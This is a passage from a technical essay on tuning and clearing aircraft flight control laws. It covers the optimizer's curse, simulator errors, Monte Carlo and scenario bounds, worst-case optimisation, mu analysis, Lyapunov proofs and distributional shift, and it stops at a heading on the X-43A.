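Suppose n candidates all have the same true value μ, and each reading is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The readings differ only in their errors, so whoever picks the highest reading picks the largest error. On average,

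best reading = μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

The effect doesn't depend on equal true values or normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that each estimate is right on average. If A is the chosen candidate and B is the truly best one, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, since otherwise B would have been chosen, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, so A's must average zero or more.

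The overestimate is largest when the candidates' true values are equal. This matters for tuning because a search often spends its later trials on small variations of its best settings, whose true values are nearly equal. With three candidates, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations if their true values are equal and 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the second case, but Smith and Winkler found an error in their simulation and corrected the figure in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

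Suppose a thousand candidate gain sets for the pitch loop must each have a gain margin of at least 6 dB, but every set has a true margin of 5 dB and should fail. A linear model would give the margin exactly, but here the engineers estimate it from simulated responses in turbulence, with a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. To pass, a set needs an error of at least +1 dB, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent, so about 23 of the thousand pass. The largest of a thousand independent, normally distributed errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages 5 + 0.5 × 3.24 = 6.6 dB, which is 0.6 dB above the requirement.

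The engineers then estimate the margin of that set again, in new turbulence. The new error is independent of the old one, so the set passes only about 2.3 per cent of the time, like any other 5 dB design. If the engineers instead reuse the same random seed, the number from which the computer generates the turbulence, they will get the same 6.6 dB.

| Gain sets tried, all truly 5 dB | Average best reading | Chance that at least one passes |
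|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 dB | 2.3% |
| 10 | 5.8 dB | 21% |
| 30 | 6.0 dB | 50% |
| 100 | 6.3 dB | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.6 dB | over 99.9% |

Picking the best score tends to inflate it less when the candidates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be high or low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst picks a high one. If both estimates are always high or low together, the winner's estimate is right on average. Engineers can use this by flying every candidate through the same turbulence, which makes the comparison fairer, but any error that turbulence introduces remains in the winning score.

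Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) study the same bias in robot controllers in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator draws masses, friction coefficients and similar quantities at random, and the search maximises the average score over the draws. The winning controller is partly fitted to those particular draws, so its score overstates how well it would perform on average across all possible draws. They prove that the bias is never negative and shrinks as the number of draws grows, and they stop training when an estimate of the remaining gap is small enough. Their analysis assumes that the simulator could have drawn the real robot's physical properties.

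### Errors that fresh samples repeat

When the simulator is wrong, rerunning it with new turbulence doesn't help, because every run contains the same error. The error can also be largest at the gains the search tends to select.

If the simulated elevator actuator responds 0.05 seconds sooner than the real one, the simulation overstates phase margin in proportion to the crossover frequency, by about 9 degrees at 3 radians per second and 29 degrees at 10. The design with the higher crossover frequency follows commands more closely in simulation and appears to have a phase margin of 50 degrees, so it scores best. On the aircraft, its margin is 21 degrees. Even a thousand new simulated flights would not reveal the error, because they would all use the same actuator model.

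*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), which deals with a four-legged robot whose control parameters were optimised in simulation, gives the general reason. An optimiser favours parameters that raise the score, even when they do so through an effect that the simulation models badly.

Policies can fail outside the simulator in which they learned, as Singh found in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026). Singh trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D robot inside many learned simulators, each a neural network that predicts the robot's next state and then uses its own predictions as input. Most of the policies failed when tested in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. Every network that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still.

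The training data probably contributed to this. The data covered 200 seconds of simulated trotting in which the robot never fell, so a network trained only on them had no example of a fall. Once a policy departed from the trot, nothing in the data supported the network's predictions. Singh used no hardware, so these failures occurred in a second simulator, a MuJoCo model he built by hand.

In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies for a small four-legged robot in simulation, then ran ten of them on the real robot for ten minutes each. The ten were spread evenly over simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. Lucky scores probably explain little of the change in order, because the team didn't pick only the top scorers. The result shows that a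 simulated ranking can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the winner exploited an error.

### Requirements missing from the score

A perfect simulator and noise-free scores don't help if the written objective leaves something out, as it did for the controller whose gains all went to zero to save energy. The pitch-loop objective measured only how closely the pitch rate followed the command, so a gain that kept the elevator actuator twitching in response to sensor noise wouldn't be penalized for the wear. A fuselage vibration could show up in the simulated accelerations without affecting the score. If the simulated pilot is a recorded list of stick movements, it can't react to the aircraft, so no trial can produce a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the motion going.

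The Open Ant's reward had a gap of this kind. It measured only how far the robot moved in the desired direction at each step. The simulated benchmark that inspired the robot also penalises large actions and, optionally, large contact forces. Lupu and colleagues left these terms out to keep the reward simple, so a gentler gait that covered the same distance scored no higher. During development the feet wore down, shells cracked and plastic gears wore out. The team blamed ground impacts, loads on the joints and accumulated stress, and strengthened the parts. It did not compare rewards, so it is unclear whether penalising impacts would have prevented the damage.

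Engineers can add a missing requirement once they know about it. In the inverted-pendulum problem that Hewing and colleagues used as a test, the system chattered, meaning it switched rapidly between controllers. A requirement written in temporal logic prevented this, but someone first had to recognise chattering as a fault.

### Engineers also tune until the test passes

A defender of automatic tuning could reply that engineers also adjust gains by hand until the tests pass, usually without correcting the final margin for the number of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to hand tuning, so an engineer who tries 30 of the 5 dB gain sets has an even chance of finding one that passes. Software at least logs every trial, while an engineer may not remember how many there were.

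Bayesian optimisation with a few tens of trials is therefore no more prone to overrating its best result than an engineer who runs as many trials by hand. A genetic algorithm or a reinforcement-learning campaign may compare thousands of candidates. Going from 30 candidates to a thousand raises the average overestimate only from 2.0 to 3.2 standard deviations, but it raises the chance of at least one false pass from a half to near certainty.

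An independent review helps only if it uses cases that played no part in the tuning. A clearance team that runs its own grid on a finished design gets something close to a fresh estimate. If the design fails and the engineers retune it on the failed cases, a later pass on those cases is weaker evidence. With manual tuning, engineers may do this a few times in a project. If they connect the search directly to the clearance software, the search uses the clearance cases on every trial, and passing them is very weak evidence.

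Knowledge probably makes the biggest difference. The thousand gain sets in the illustration were equally bad, but an engineer doesn't choose gains at random. The physical reasoning behind the 1/Q rule gives an engineer reason to expect a good margin before any test, and to doubt a gain set that measures 1.6 dB better than similar ones. A search can use some of this knowledge, for example by using calculated gain margins to rule out settings before the first trial. Engineers' knowledge also has gaps, as the missing mode in the Black Hawk's yaw model showed.

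### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for a lucky score is for the engineers to set aside some turbulence records, loadings and flight conditions before the search starts, and test only the final choice on them. In the illustration, this test rejects the winning 5 dB design nearly 98 per cent of the time. But the protection weakens each time the engineers reuse the reserved scenarios. If they tested the 23 passing designs one by one until one passed again, the chance of a false pass would rise from 2.3 to 41 per cent. Noise can also make a good design fail. A design with a true margin of 6.5 dB would fail about one time in six, so the final test needs more runs than an ordinary trial.

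A separate check can also expose approximations that the search made to save time. Shi, Fang and Holzapfel (2020), in *Polynomial Chaos-Based Flight Control Optimization with Guaranteed Probabilistic Performance*, tuned four gains of a pitch controller while three aerodynamic coefficients varied at random. The quick formula they used during the search put the probability of overshooting by more than 20 per cent at 1.29 per cent, while a more careful calculation on the finished design gave 1.88 per cent. Both figures were well below the limit of 15 per cent, so the error did no harm here, but it was largest for the rarest of the three events they examined. The error came from the approximation rather than from luck in the selection. Both calculations used the same aircraft model, so neither could reveal a fault in that model.

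A second simulator might reveal that the best-scoring result is overrated, particularly if a different team built it from different data. But a disagreement between two simulators doesn't show which is right, and two that share the same wind-tunnel data can make the same errors. Accuracy on recorded data is also not enough to show that a simulator is reliable. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on data from MuJoCo. All 18 then predicted better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed in MuJoCo. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a more direct measure, the correlation between scores in simulation and scores on the real system. To calculate it for an aircraft, a team would have to fly several designs, including some that it expects to be worse.

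Engineers can also keep the search within the region where they trust the simulator. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose policy was trained in a simulator with no wake and an actuator model that barely resembled the real motor. The team limited what the policy could command, reasoning that the simulator was reliable only for moderate swimming motions and that anything a simulator cannot penalise is "free reward". The policy worked on the real robot, but the team never tried an unrestricted policy on it, so the limits may not be the reason.

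*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) changes the real actuator's low-level controller so that the actuator behaves like the idealised one in simulation. This works only within the hardware's speed and force limits.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. If the engineer expected margins of about 5 dB, give or take 0.5 dB, a reading of 6.6 dB with an error of 0.5 dB becomes 5.8 dB, and the design fails. A Gaussian process pulls its predictions towards the expected average in a similar way. Ben-Haim asks where the prior expectation is supposed to come from. An engineer who had expected 6.5 dB would have passed the same design.

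Another option is to penalise uncertainty. A large standard deviation makes a candidate worth trying during a Bayesian search, but it should count against the candidate in the final choice. In parafoil guidance, Hewing and colleagues penalised the variance of a Gaussian process so that the planner would tend to stay in the region covered by data. The mean position error was a quarter lower than with their simpler planner, but they had also changed the flight model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

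A penalty also works only as well as the uncertainty estimate it is based on. The simulator that Singh examined makes five predictions at once and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. This measure ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, when a well-calibrated estimate would have included 68 per cent. Engineers can therefore use the disagreement to steer a search away from doubtful regions, but not to decide how many decibels to subtract from a margin.

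Engineers can also prefer a flat optimum, where neighbouring settings score almost as well, to a sharp one. If the search tested the neighbours separately, they are unlikely to have all scored well by chance. Small differences between the model and the aircraft often act like small changes in gain, which raise the cost only slightly at a flat optimum. In the pitch-loop search, averaging each predicted cost with those of its two neighbours gives 1.73 at +2 dB and 1.76 at 0 dB, so +2 dB remains the better choice.

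Ben-Haim describes a related rule called robust-satisficing. The engineer sets the value that the design must reach, then picks the candidate that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. If the requirement is 6 dB, a reading of 6.6 dB with a standard deviation of 0.5 dB is 1.2 standard deviations above it. A reading of 6.3 dB with a standard deviation of 0.1 dB is three standard deviations above it, so the engineer picks the candidate with the lower reading. Neither preference protects against an error that affects all the neighbours alike. For example, the missing 0.05 seconds of actuator delay would reduce the phase margin across the whole flat region.

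If these checks reuse the search's score, they will all miss any requirement the score omits. Engineers can look for missing requirements by plotting the elevator's movement, running every clearance criterion on the result, including those the search didn't use, and having a pilot fly it in the simulator.

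## Searching for the worst case and proving there is none

Testing on reserved turbulence records and loadings can show that a good score was luck, but it covers only a few cases. Clearance has to cover every allowed combination of the uncertain parameters, and the usual grid of test values becomes impractically large when there are many parameters. Suppose the pitch loop has ten, including mass, centre of gravity, actuator lag and several aerodynamic coefficients. Five values of each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, cases for every flight condition, which would take about 11 days to run at a tenth of a second per case. Engineers usually test only the two ends of each range, which cuts the number to 1,024.

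Even the full grid can miss the worst case. Suppose the fuselage's bending frequency falls as the fuel load rises, and the control loop amplifies vibration only in a narrow band of frequencies. The aircraft could be well damped with the tanks 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent full, and still vibrate badly at 60 per cent.

### Finding a failure and excluding one

COFCLUO, the European project on civil aircraft that ran from 2007 to 2010, sorted the alternatives to gridding into two groups. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, explains what each group can establish. Methods in the first group search the nonlinear aircraft model for a failure. Any failure they find proves that the design fails at that point of the model, but they can miss failures at points they don't check.

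Methods in the second group try to prove that a continuous region contains no failure. They turn the question into a convex optimisation problem, so the solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the global one. If the proof succeeds, every point in the region is clear, including the points a grid would skip. If it fails, engineers can't tell whether the region is unsafe or the method is too crude. The proof also applies only to a simplified model, so its result can be wrong if that model doesn't match the nonlinear one closely enough.

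Both groups of methods work on learned gains as they do on hand-tuned ones, but a learned function that runs on board also needs methods for verifying neural networks.

### Random sampling

Monte Carlo analysis needs a simulator, a pass-or-fail criterion, and a probability distribution for the uncertain parameters and disturbances. Engineers draw N random scenarios, simulate the design in each, and count the failures.

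Suppose the design really fails in more than a fraction ε of scenarios. Each run then passes with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent runs all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Engineers choose N so that this is no more than a small number δ, which gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, N is 688. A design that fails in more than 1 per cent of scenarios has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through 688 runs without a failure. If the engineers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need 920 runs.

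The formula doesn't contain the number of uncertain parameters, so ten parameters need no more runs than one. But the claim is much weaker than clearance of a region, because the permitted 1 per cent of failures may all occur in the same place. If half a per cent of the random scenarios fall in a narrow band near the speed of sound, a design that fails every time in that band still meets the limit. Ruling out rare failures also takes many runs. Showing that fewer than one scenario in a million fails takes 6.9 million runs without a failure, and the failure rates per flight hour that matter for airliners are lower still.

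Engineers often want to know the spread of outcomes as well as the number of failures, but estimating that spread with a histogram of many variables takes a very large number of runs. In *A Probabilistic Method for Nonlinear Robustness Analysis of F-16 Controllers*, Halder, Lee and Bhattacharya (2014) calculate how the probability density changes along each simulated trajectory, so every run also returns a density value. Their results for an F-16 model at a constant altitude of 10,000 feet agreed with Monte Carlo simulation. The method requires an initial probability distribution and a model to simulate.

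### Sampling a design that a search has chosen

The figure of 688 is for a design that engineers fixed before they drew the scenarios. If they instead try many designs on the same scenarios and keep one that never failed, the optimiser's curse applies.

Suppose engineers list 1,000 candidate gain sets in advance, and call a candidate bad if its failure probability exceeds ε. Each bad candidate passes all N runs with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is below 1,000 × (1 − ε)ᴺ. This union bound holds even though the candidates share their scenarios. For ε = 0.01, keeping the bound at 0.001 takes 1,375 failure-free runs. That is twice as many scenarios as a single candidate needs, but simulating every candidate in every scenario takes about 1.4 million simulations.

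A Bayesian search has no list of gains fixed in advance, because its earlier results determine which gains it tries next. If it tries 40 gains on one set of scenarios, the engineers can't replace 1,000 with 40 in the union bound, because a different set of scenarios would have led the search to different gains. The bound has to count every design the search might have produced, and nobody can list those.

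The simplest remedy is to freeze the final design and run 688 fresh scenarios on it. If it fails, the engineers can retune it and test it on another fresh batch. The error probabilities add up, so ten rounds have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing a design that breaks the limit.

Scenario theory, which Calafiore and Campi developed in the mid-2000s, can sometimes give a bound without fresh runs. In a convex design problem with d adjustable numbers, the best design that passes every sampled scenario depends on at most d of those scenarios. Removing any of the others would leave the design unchanged, which limits how far it can overfit the sample. With the same ε and δ, a later, sharper version of the theorem requires 688 scenarios when d is 1 and 920 when d is 2.

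Tuning a control law is seldom a convex problem. Later extensions of the theory cover non-convex searches, but they require counting, after the search, how many scenarios the result depended on. For a Bayesian search, this could mean repeating the search with scenarios removed, and checking the result with fresh runs will often take less computation.

These bounds all hold only for scenarios drawn from the same distribution and flown in the same simulator as the test runs. If the real centre of gravity lies outside the assumed range, or the simulator lacks a mode like the one missing from the Black Hawk's yaw model, the bound doesn't apply to the aircraft, however many runs the design has passed.

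### Optimising against the design

Random scenarios rarely include an obscure, bad combination of parameter values. Worst-case optimisation searches for one by holding the gains fixed and varying the uncertain parameters to make a criterion as bad as possible. It needs a range for each uncertain parameter but no probabilities.

Each trial can take a lot of computing. *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, a chapter on a simulated fighter called HIRM+, explains that every trial requires a new steady flight state and a new linear model. The team saved time by handling the aircraft and its controller separately and then joining the two linear models.

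Selier and colleagues describe a joint project that the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR) ran from 1999 to 2002, with HIRM+ as the main test case. Seven teams applied five new techniques to HIRM+, and ten flight-control specialists from industry rated the techniques for generality, conservatism, reliability and effort. The specialists judged worst-case optimisation the most promising because it works with any criterion, linear or nonlinear, that an engineer can express mathematically. Civil manufacturers had particular reason to agree, since they do more nonlinear than linear analysis. The ratings were qualitative, and the teams used only four criteria at a limited number of flight conditions.

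The specialists also noted that a global search isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. According to TRIMIS, this is because the problem can have several local optima, and a search that stops at one may lead engineers to the wrong conclusion. Many global search algorithms also have settings that an ordinary engineer may find hard to understand.

Researchers have tried to reduce the risk by combining methods. *Hybrid Optimisation schemes for the clearance of flight control laws* uses differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, to explore widely, and a local search, which follows the slope of the criterion, to refine what it finds. The combination showed promise for reliability and speed on a detailed model of a high-performance aircraft. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, in *Optimisation-based flight control law clearance*, also let the search choose the pilot's inputs, which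 a grid of fixed manoeuvres can't do.

Even a search that finds the worst case can miss other critical regions. *Clustering in Optimisation-Based FCS Clearance* (2024) describes a setup that can evaluate millions of scenarios, but points out that optimisers tend to find a critical region early and then keep converging on it. Clearance engineers want to know about every critical region, because repairing only the worst case may leave an unrelated problem elsewhere in the flight envelope.

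Engineers also cannot use the number of optimised trials in the Monte Carlo formula, even if ten thousand of them produce no failure. The formula assumes independent draws, and each optimised trial depends on the ones before it.

### Bayesian optimisation as the opponent

A Bayesian search can also look for a design's worst case. Here the Gaussian process models how the design's performance varies with the uncertain parameters, and the acquisition function favours points where performance might be worst.

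In the AI4GNC study, Hewing and colleagues used their tuning tool, GncTuner, to test the parafoil's guidance in two ways. One test varied the uncertain parameters within a fixed region to produce the worst outcome. The other looked for a robustness radius, the distance within which the design keeps a required level of performance.

One experiment tested how far the craft could be from the best starting position for the final guidance phase, the second waypoint, and still land acceptably in winds that varied in all three dimensions. The team used 200 simulations to search roughly two kilometres on either side of the waypoint. The acceptable distance depended heavily on direction, and the team took the robustness radius from the worst direction found.

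The dependence on direction is useful to an engineer, who might move the waypoint or change the approach. The radius is only an estimate, because a failing position closer to the waypoint could lie between the points tested, which would make the true radius smaller. The 200 points would be about 280 metres apart if they were spread evenly over a square four kilometres wide, and a Bayesian search doesn't spread them evenly. As in tuning, the tool was more reliable with few parameters and well-controlled noise.

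### When one method both tunes and checks

Using GncTuner for both jobs does no harm when the tool finds a failure, because anyone can rerun the scenario to confirm the failure, however it was found.

But when a search finds no failure, the conclusion rests on assumptions already used in tuning. In the fuel-load example, suppose the Gaussian process has a length scale of half a tank. It then treats 60 per cent fuel as almost the same as 50 per cent, so the tuning misses the vibration. If the same model guides the search, it will predict a good result at 60 per cent with little uncertainty, and the search will probably run its trials elsewhere. A search that reuses the tuning score will also miss any failure the score doesn't measure.

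The same problem can arise without a Gaussian process. Shi and colleagues tuned their pitch controller with a polynomial surrogate fitted to simulations at 64 combinations of three aerodynamic coefficients. To validate the result, they fitted a second set of polynomials that also described how the response changed over time. Their procedure draws its random samples from this second surrogate instead of the full simulation. These samples take little computation, but they can't reveal behaviour the polynomials miss, and the polynomials are accurate only if the response is smooth enough. The 64 combinations form a grid with four values per coefficient. The same kind of grid for ten coefficients would need 1,048,576 combinations, although sparser arrangements need fewer.

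Random runs in the full simulator are a better check because they don't assume that the response is smooth. Engineers can also use a different kind of optimiser to search for the worst case and have the clearance team choose the criteria.

### Mu analysis

A proof that covers a continuous region needs a model in a special form, called a linear fractional representation. Engineers first write each uncertain parameter as its nominal value plus a scaled unknown. If they know the elevator's effectiveness to within 20 per cent, they write it as the nominal value × (1 + 0.2δ), where δ lies between −1 and +1. *Robust Monolithic versus Distributed Control/Structure Co-Optimization of Flexible Space Systems* (Sanfedino, Alazard and colleagues, 2023) treats a spacecraft's uncertain vibration frequencies in a similar way. Engineers then rearrange the equations so that all the known dynamics are in one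 block, G, and the unknown δs are in another, Δ.

The structured singular value, written μ (mu), measures how small a change in the unknowns could make the loop unstable. At each frequency,

μ = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − GΔ) = 0)

where the size of Δ is its largest δ, ignoring sign. The determinant reaches zero when an oscillation at that frequency can just sustain itself. If the loop is stable at the nominal values and μ stays below 1 at every frequency, no combination of parameters within the stated ranges can make it unstable.

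With one uncertain parameter, μ is the ordinary gain margin in another form. Suppose the pitch loop has a gain margin of 6 dB, and its gain is uncertain by 40 per cent either way. Only an increase in gain can make the loop unstable, and the gain would have to double. That 100 per cent increase is 2.5 times the stated uncertainty, so μ peaks at 1/2.5 = 0.4. With ten parameters, the calculation also covers all the ways they could combine.

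Software usually can't calculate μ exactly for a large problem, so it calculates an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound of 0.8 proves that the loop is stable across the whole region and would remain so if every range grew by 25 per cent. A lower bound above 1 means that some combination within the ranges makes the loop unstable. If the bounds are 0.7 and 1.1, the engineers don't know whether the region is safe.

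Selier and colleagues report that industry valued the method's ability to clear whole regions but considered it too conservative for final clearance. The specialists recommended it for the end of design or the start of clearance. Building the linear fractional representation took a large share of the work. Sanfedino and colleagues add that the computation is slow when an uncertain parameter appears many times in the equations, as airspeed does in an aircraft model.

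A proof based on a linear model also can't rule out a nonlinear failure. Halder and colleagues give the example of the F/A-18 fighter. Several were lost to a nonlinear motion called the "falling leaf", which linear robustness analysis had not detected.

### The grid underneath the proof

Garulli, Masi and colleagues (2010) describe in *Final Report WP2.3* how COFCLUO applied mu analysis and a second kind of proof to models of a passenger aircraft. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA did the mu analysis. It had to start from separate numerical models, each for one flight condition and loading, and interpolated between them to get a single linear fractional representation.

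ONERA proposed a way to allow for the error introduced by simplifying the models. Engineers compare the rate at which each mode of the aircraft grows or decays in the simplified model with the rate in the original models. They take the largest difference as the modelling error and require every mode in the simplified model to decay at least that fast. If the largest difference is 0.05 per second, for example, a mode that decays at 0.03 per second in the simplified model doesn't pass.

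The team could measure this error only at the points where it had original models. Interpolation normally fits best at those points, so the measured error may be too small. ONERA recommended building the simplified model from a coarse grid and checking it on a much denser one, but the project had only a very coarse grid. The proof covers every point of the simplified model, but the team could check how well that model represents the aircraft only at a finite list of points.

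The approach could still suit a tuning loop. If engineers change a gain by an amount that is small compared with the gain itself, they can add the change to the simplified model and repeat the proof without a full new validation. A learned search may make large changes, and engineers would then have to measure the modelling error again.

### Lyapunov and sum-of-squares certificates

The University of Siena used Lyapunov functions for its share of the COFCLUO proofs. A Lyapunov function V assigns zero to steady flight and a positive number to every disturbance from it, much as energy does. If V decreases along every possible motion, all disturbances die away. For a linear model dx/dt = Ax, V is usually xᵀPx, and the matrices P and −(AᵀP + PA) must both be positive definite. A matrix M is positive definite if xᵀMx is positive for every non-zero x. Finding such a P is a convex problem.

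This can show what happens between tested points. Suppose A varies linearly with one uncertain parameter, and the same P satisfies the condition at both ends of the range. At every point in between, AᵀP + PA is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so it meets the condition there too, and checking the two ends is enough to cover the whole range.

Real aircraft models depend on their parameters in more complicated ways, so the Siena team used conditions with additional unknown matrices. Letting P change with the parameters makes the method less conservative, but each problem takes longer to solve. When a proof failed, the team divided the region into smaller tiles and tried again on each. Before each attempt, it tested a grid of ten values per parameter inside the tile, because one unstable point would make a proof impossible.

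The table gives the computing times for a flexible aircraft as the number of uncertain loadings grew. The methods cleared the entire range in every case.

| Uncertain loading | Fastest reported method | Slowest reported method |
|---|---|---|
| Centre tank | 4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Centre and outer tanks | 6 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Both tanks and payload | 34 hours | 143 hours |

The computer is now old, but the growth in computing time from seconds to days with only two more parameters would still be a problem, and ten parameters would probably have been too many for these methods. A grid of five values for each of the same three quantities has only 125 cases. The proof takes far more computation than checking those cases, but it covers the whole continuous range.

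Sum-of-squares methods extend the idea to nonlinear models written as polynomials. They look for a polynomial V and show that both V and its rate of decrease are sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it is never negative. The search for such a form is again convex. Halder and colleagues point out that the result depends on how well the approximate formulas represent the real aerodynamics, and that large systems still require a lot of computation.

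### COFCLUO's results and Airbus's plans

COFCLUO had two benchmark problems. The first treated the aircraft as rigid but kept its nonlinear behaviour, and covered a wide range of pilot inputs and winds. The second included structural bending, which on large aircraft occurs at frequencies close to those of the flight motions that the control law manages.

In the Siena results for the flexible model, with Mach number and airspeed uncertain, the strongest proof method took 30 hours and cleared every tile in which gridding had found no unstable point. The fastest took eight and a half hours but left about 1 per cent of that area undecided.

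Results for the nonlinear benchmark depended on how strict the stability requirement was. When mass and centre of gravity varied and the team required strict stability, the grid showed unstable points across at least 90 per cent of the range in all eight models tested. The actual criterion allowed a slow divergence if it took more than six seconds to double. Under that criterion, a single proof cleared each model in three to seven minutes.

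Actuator limits were harder to handle. An elevator that reaches its maximum rate cannot follow the full command, and the team represented the missing part as an unknown fraction between 0 and 1 that could change at any moment. With limits on both position and rate, none of the models passed. The team found constant fractions that made each model diverge too quickly, so a less conservative proof using the same description would also have failed. The real limiter may behave better than the worst case in that description. With position limits alone, the models passed, so the engineers knew to concentrate on the rate limits.

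ONERA wanted to compare its mu analysis with Monte Carlo, which was one of Airbus's two main methods, along with gridding. It couldn't, because the project had no tool for building an original model at an arbitrary point, so the approach still needed that test.

Airbus hoped the new techniques would either find worst cases faster or clear a continuous region instead of a finite set of points. According to CORDIS, Airbus intended to use them in its development process and, once it was confident in them, might propose that the airworthiness authorities accept them for official clearance. CORDIS calls the techniques very promising, but that is the project's assessment of its own work.

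ONERA suggested a similar progression. Engineers would first use the proofs to locate the critical regions and concentrate their Monte Carlo runs there. Later, the proofs could replace those runs for some stability criteria, but only after engineers had thoroughly validated the simplified model. Validating that model would itself require Monte Carlo simulations.

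## When the aircraft differs from the data and the simulator

A Monte Carlo campaign or a mu proof clears a model of the aircraft, and the real aircraft may differ from that model. The aircraft may carry an untested load, collect ice, or move under its new gains in ways it never did under the old ones. These are examples of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers learned or tested a result and those in which they use it.

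### Kinds of shift

Suppose engineers fit a model of the aircraft's pitching motion to flight records. Each record pairs conditions x, such as airspeed, loading and elevator deflection, with a response y, such as pitch acceleration. The distribution of conditions, p(x), and the relation between conditions and the aircraft's response, p(y|x), can each change.

An untested loading changes p(x). Suppose the records cover centres of gravity between 20 and 30 per cent of the way back along the wing's chord, and an operator's cargo puts it at 34 per cent. The physics is the same, but the model has to extrapolate. Moving the centre of gravity back weakens the aircraft's natural tendency to return to a steady angle of attack. At 34 per cent the aircraft may be only slightly less stable, or it may be unstable without feedback, and engineers can't tell which from the existing records.

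Ice changes p(y|x), so the aircraft responds differently at the same airspeed, loading and elevator deflection. A worn, loose actuator or a modified wing has the same kind of effect. Adding more records from before the change only makes the engineers more confident in a relation that no longer holds.

The new controller can also cause a shift by itself. Suppose the elevator never moved faster than 25 degrees per second with the old gain, and the actuator's limit is 40. Doubling the gain could command 50 degrees per second, and the elevator would then lag behind its commands. A model fitted to the old records may not include the rate limit, because the elevator never reached it in those records. Singh's walking policies failed for a related reason. They soon departed from the steady trot in the training data.

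Feedback also makes the old records less informative than their number suggests. Suppose the pitch rate q follows dq/dt = −a × q + b × u, where a is the aircraft's natural damping, b is the elevator's effectiveness and u is the elevator's deflection. While the pilot commands no pitch rate, the controller sets u = −K × q, so

dq/dt = −(a + b × K) × q

Engineers can determine only the sum a + bK from the records. If the gain K is 1 and disturbances decay at a rate of 3 per second, then a = 1 with b = 2 fits the data as well as a = 2 with b = 1. If the engineers then raise K to 2, the first model predicts a decay rate of 5 per second and the second predicts 4. A model can therefore predict well under the old gain and badly under the new one, even if the aircraft hasn't changed. Engineers avoid this by adding elevator movements that don't come from the feedback.

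### Margin that a search can spend

The pitch-loop search reduced the gain margin from the hand design's 12 dB to 10 dB, and stopped there only because higher gains were predicted to score worse. Its objective did not reward margin above the required 6 dB, so if the predicted score had kept improving, the search would have raised the gain until the margin was 6 dB. If the real aircraft has an effect missing from the model that reduces the margin by 7 dB, the hand-designed loop has 5 dB left and the search's choice has 3 dB, but a loop at the 6 dB limit is unstable.

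An engineer may leave spare margin on purpose, or may leave it by stopping tuning once the aircraft flies well. Either way, the margin protects against errors that nobody has listed. A search will treat this margin as unused unless the engineer writes it into the constraints.

A search can also overfit its gains to the conditions it was given. In *TACO*, Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025) measured this on a simulated quadrotor. They used Bayesian optimisation to tune eight gains separately for each of four trajectories, similar in shape but increasingly fast, then flew every trajectory with every set of gains. The table gives the tracking error in metres.

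| Gains tuned for | Slow trajectory | Medium | Fast | Extra fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.012 | 0.074 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Fast | 0.092 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Extra fast | 0.087 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The quadrotor flew each trajectory best with that trajectory's own gains, although on the fast one the extra-fast gains did equally well to the precision reported. Using the slow gains on the extra-fast trajectory added 47 centimetres of error, whereas using the extra-fast gains on the slow trajectory added only 7.5. If the required speed is unknown, an engineer should therefore choose the extra-fast gains, which have the lowest average error over the four trajectories. A search that used only the slow trajectory would have rejected them, because their error there was seven times that of the slow gains.

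This result applies only partly to aeroplanes. The team changed only the commanded path, so the cross-test covers new inputs but not changes to the vehicle such as ice or wear. It measured tracking error, not stability margin. A quadrotor steers with its rotors, while an aeroplane's elevator becomes more effective as dynamic pressure rises. The aeroplane's gain schedule already corrects for much of that change. The controller in the study also did not account for motor lag or limits, which matter more at high speed. Actuator limits can have a similar effect on an aeroplane, but the table does not show how large it would be.

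The study also does not show that hand tuning is safer. In another test, Sanghvi and colleagues flew 50 difficult trajectories with gains that a practitioner had tuned by hand, and 11 flights failed, meaning that the error exceeded 5 metres. Only one failed with fixed gains optimised separately for each trajectory. Those gains had the advantage of being tuned on the same trajectories used to test them, so the test involved no shift, but the hand-tuned gains clearly left little margin for hard manoeuvres.

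### The loss of the first X-43A

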